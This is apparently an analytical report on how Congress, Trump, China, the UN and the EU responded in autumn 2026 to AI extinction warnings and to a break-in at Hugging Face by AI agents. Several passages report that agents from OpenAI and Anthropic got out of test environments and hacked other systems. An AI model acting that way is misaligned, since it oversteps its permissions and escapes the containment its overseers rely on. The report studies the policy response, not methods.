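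The narrower bills had a better chance. The FRONTIER Act, which Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors, would make the largest developers publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. Smaller developers would have lighter duties or none. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Critics of regulatory capture might object most to these uniform standards, because companies have long wanted to deal with one set of rules.

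Congress had many proposals for AI legislation but too few votes. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, wrote on September 14 that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow.

### Trump from "hoax" to "guardrails"

President Trump first dismissed the September warnings. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In the same speech he proposed dropping the word "artificial", which he said "makes it sound fake", and speaking of superintelligence instead. People who fear superintelligence use the word for something that nobody should build yet, but Trump described it as a prize, saying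 that whoever won it would win and that the United States was ahead.

Trump's tone then changed. On October 4 he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

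Between September and November, Trump went from denying the danger to admitting some of it, but he did not come to accept strict rules. His apparent concession, the "guardrails" remark, came with a condition about China that almost any strict law could fail to meet, and the November statement came after it. The warnings appear to have worked if judged only by his statements about risk, but his statements about regulation hardly changed.

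His administration's actions are harder to classify than his statements. In June, before the break-in and Coxon's post, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Mythos returned later that month in a limited form with extra safeguards. The White House had also set up a voluntary scheme that let the government get up to 30 days of early access to new models. Both steps came before the September warnings, so neither was a response to them. Officials were evidently willing to intervene forcefully against a particular model, even though the president opposed general rules.

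### China, the United Nations and the Paris Call

Chinese officials used stronger language in November than they had before. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), said the essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

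The essay weakens the common argument against slowing down that China would never take the danger seriously. It does not refute that argument, because a government can publish a warning and keep racing, as American companies have done. China's economic planning agency promised on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

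On the day Sanders and Casar presented their bill, technology executives urged the United Nations to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N*). On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Guterres cannot make governments meet this deadline, and Trump had already rejected global control of AI in front of the General Assembly.

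Two weeks earlier, on November 9, a smaller group of six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

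The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Their absence matters more than the number of signatures, because countries and companies are reluctant to slow down unless their rivals do too. Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's September essay, but Google stayed out of an agreement that required much less than the essay proposed. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 was equally unenforceable, yet 28 countries backed it, including the United States and China. The coalition had shrunk in three years even though the warnings had become much more urgent. However, the promise to share incident alerts is more specific than most of what governments agreed at Bletchley, and OpenAI's slow disclosure of the break-in shows why such a promise would be useful.

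### What had become binding by early December

By early December Congress had passed no law in response to the warnings. The clearest official act in the United States in September was an executive order Newsom signed on the 18th to speed up the implementation of an existing California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

Two other governments turned to existing laws. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). In the first week of December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since August, the EU's AI Act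 has allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Sorting the responses by what they require of companies gives a more sober picture than the headlines did:

| Response | Kind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate briefing, September 16 | Attention | Took place |
| Trump's task force, October 4 | Attention | Announced |
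| *Qiushi* essay, November | Attention | Published |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Proposal | Not law |
| Ban on superintelligence, September 23 | Proposal | Not law |
| UN framework, November 23 | Proposal | One-year target |
| Paris Call, November 9 | Voluntary promise | Signed, with no penalties |
| Newsom's order, September 18 | Use of an existing law | In force |
| California's suit, November 16 | Use of an existing law | Before a court |
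| EU investigations | Use of an existing law | Planned |

None of the new proposals had become a binding rule, which counts against the fear that panic would produce hasty laws. This does not show that the warnings failed, because three months is a short time for a legislature and Congress spent about half of it away from Washington for the elections.

### Warnings and incidents as causes

The simplest explanation for the reaction in Congress is Coxon's post, since the calls for action followed it within three days. The News International credited the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, which "a decade of hearings, forums, and vetoed bills" had not achieved.

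However, much of the legislation was older than Coxon's post, so although he made these proposals much better known, he can't have inspired them. Obernolte and his colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act almost seven weeks before the post, and before METR's report on the break-in came out in late August. Sanders had been promoting a pause since at least early August. Scribner's list of bills before Congress on September 9 includes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Axios had covered on September 3.

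Other insiders had given similar warnings without prompting a comparable rush of statements. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, left in 2024. Congress heard about all three departures and did little. This suggests that a frightening resignation was not enough by itself, and that the break-in, or the general progress of AI since then, had made Coxon's audience more willing to believe him.

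The timing of the statements suggests that the warnings had an effect beyond that of the break-in. In August the public learned how serious the break-in was, and the rush of statements came only after September 8. If the break-in had been enough to prompt them, members of Congress could have demanded action two or three weeks sooner. But Congress is normally on its summer break in August, and the six research groups published their findings about further sites in the same week as Coxon's post. Those findings may have alarmed some of the members who seemed to be reacting to him.

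The incident also led to some of the warnings, so the two should not be treated as rivals. Amodei gave the behavior of OpenAI's agents as one of his two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. Any effect his essay had in Washington was therefore partly due to the break-in.

The extinction warnings and the break-in at Hugging Face probably influenced different kinds of response. A ban on systems that could destroy humanity responds to the warnings, since the break-in alone would not have suggested one. Rules on reporting incidents and containing agents respond to the break-in. So do California's suit and the planned European investigations, because a prosecutor or regulator can act against a company only for something it did, not on a researcher's 10% estimate. This evidence suggests that the incident led to the responses with legal force, while the warnings mainly drew attention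 and encouraged the most ambitious proposals.

Engagious' focus groups support the same conclusion, since the break-in worried conservatives in them more than AI executives' opinions had. Most likely, the incident made the danger believable in September, and Coxon's post gave politicians a reason to speak about it that week. This is a judgment based on timing and content, because no one can test what would have happened without the incident or the post. The approaching election also gave members a motive to make statements whatever they believed.

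### The midterms and the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to a count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Extinction was not a leading issue for voters, but they elected a party whose members had promised throughout September to regulate AI if they won.

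In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks the election results made strong legislation much more likely. He expects a law tougher than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. One of his reasons is that lawmakers may now be less afraid of the industry's spending, because the industry committee Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered in South Carolina, while committees that favor safety rules did well.

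A bill that Trump dislikes would be harder to enact. On the highest estimates after the election, Democrats would have 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate in the Senate. To override a veto they would need two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. The morning after the election, Hashim wrote that he hoped Trump might sign a strong bill after such a defeat, but 15 days later Trump issued a statement against "any form of robust regulation".

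Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, also stresses the veto. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto as an advantage because it could push Congress toward a light law that deals with the main concerns. A law like the FRONTIER Act, which already has Republican sponsors, therefore looks much more plausible than the ban that Sanders and Casar want.

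A select committee is the easiest of the proposals to carry out, because a chamber can create its own without the president's signature. Support for one grew through the autumn. On September 29, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate panel (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After the election, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that the danger of AI automating its own research was urgent enough to justify a committee of both chambers. The main obstacle in the House was that existing committees might lose some of their jurisdiction.

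On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, whom he addressed as contenders for majority leader, asking them to consider a select committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement. The letter, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), raises young people's careers, families' energy bills and farmers' water before it mentions the experts who warn of catastrophe, which is the order polls would suggest. It uses all of these fears to support the same request. The next day, the Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating how to act quickly.

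Democrats will also be able to issue subpoenas from January 3, 2027. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) track the investigations that members have promised, which cover data centers, surveillance, privacy and the chip industry as well as AI companies. On November 23 Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, promised an inquiry into Nvidia's business conduct and its dealings with the Commerce Department. An agenda this broad leaves plenty of room to examine present harms, although members have not yet held any of these investigations.

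In September, Jeffries had not decided whether to support a select committee. That month, a program that one of his staff built with Anthropic's Claude generated advice that he seek hearings "rather than a bill" and not echo Coxon's concerns, given the company's donations to Democrats. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that his office said he had not known about the program and never used its material.
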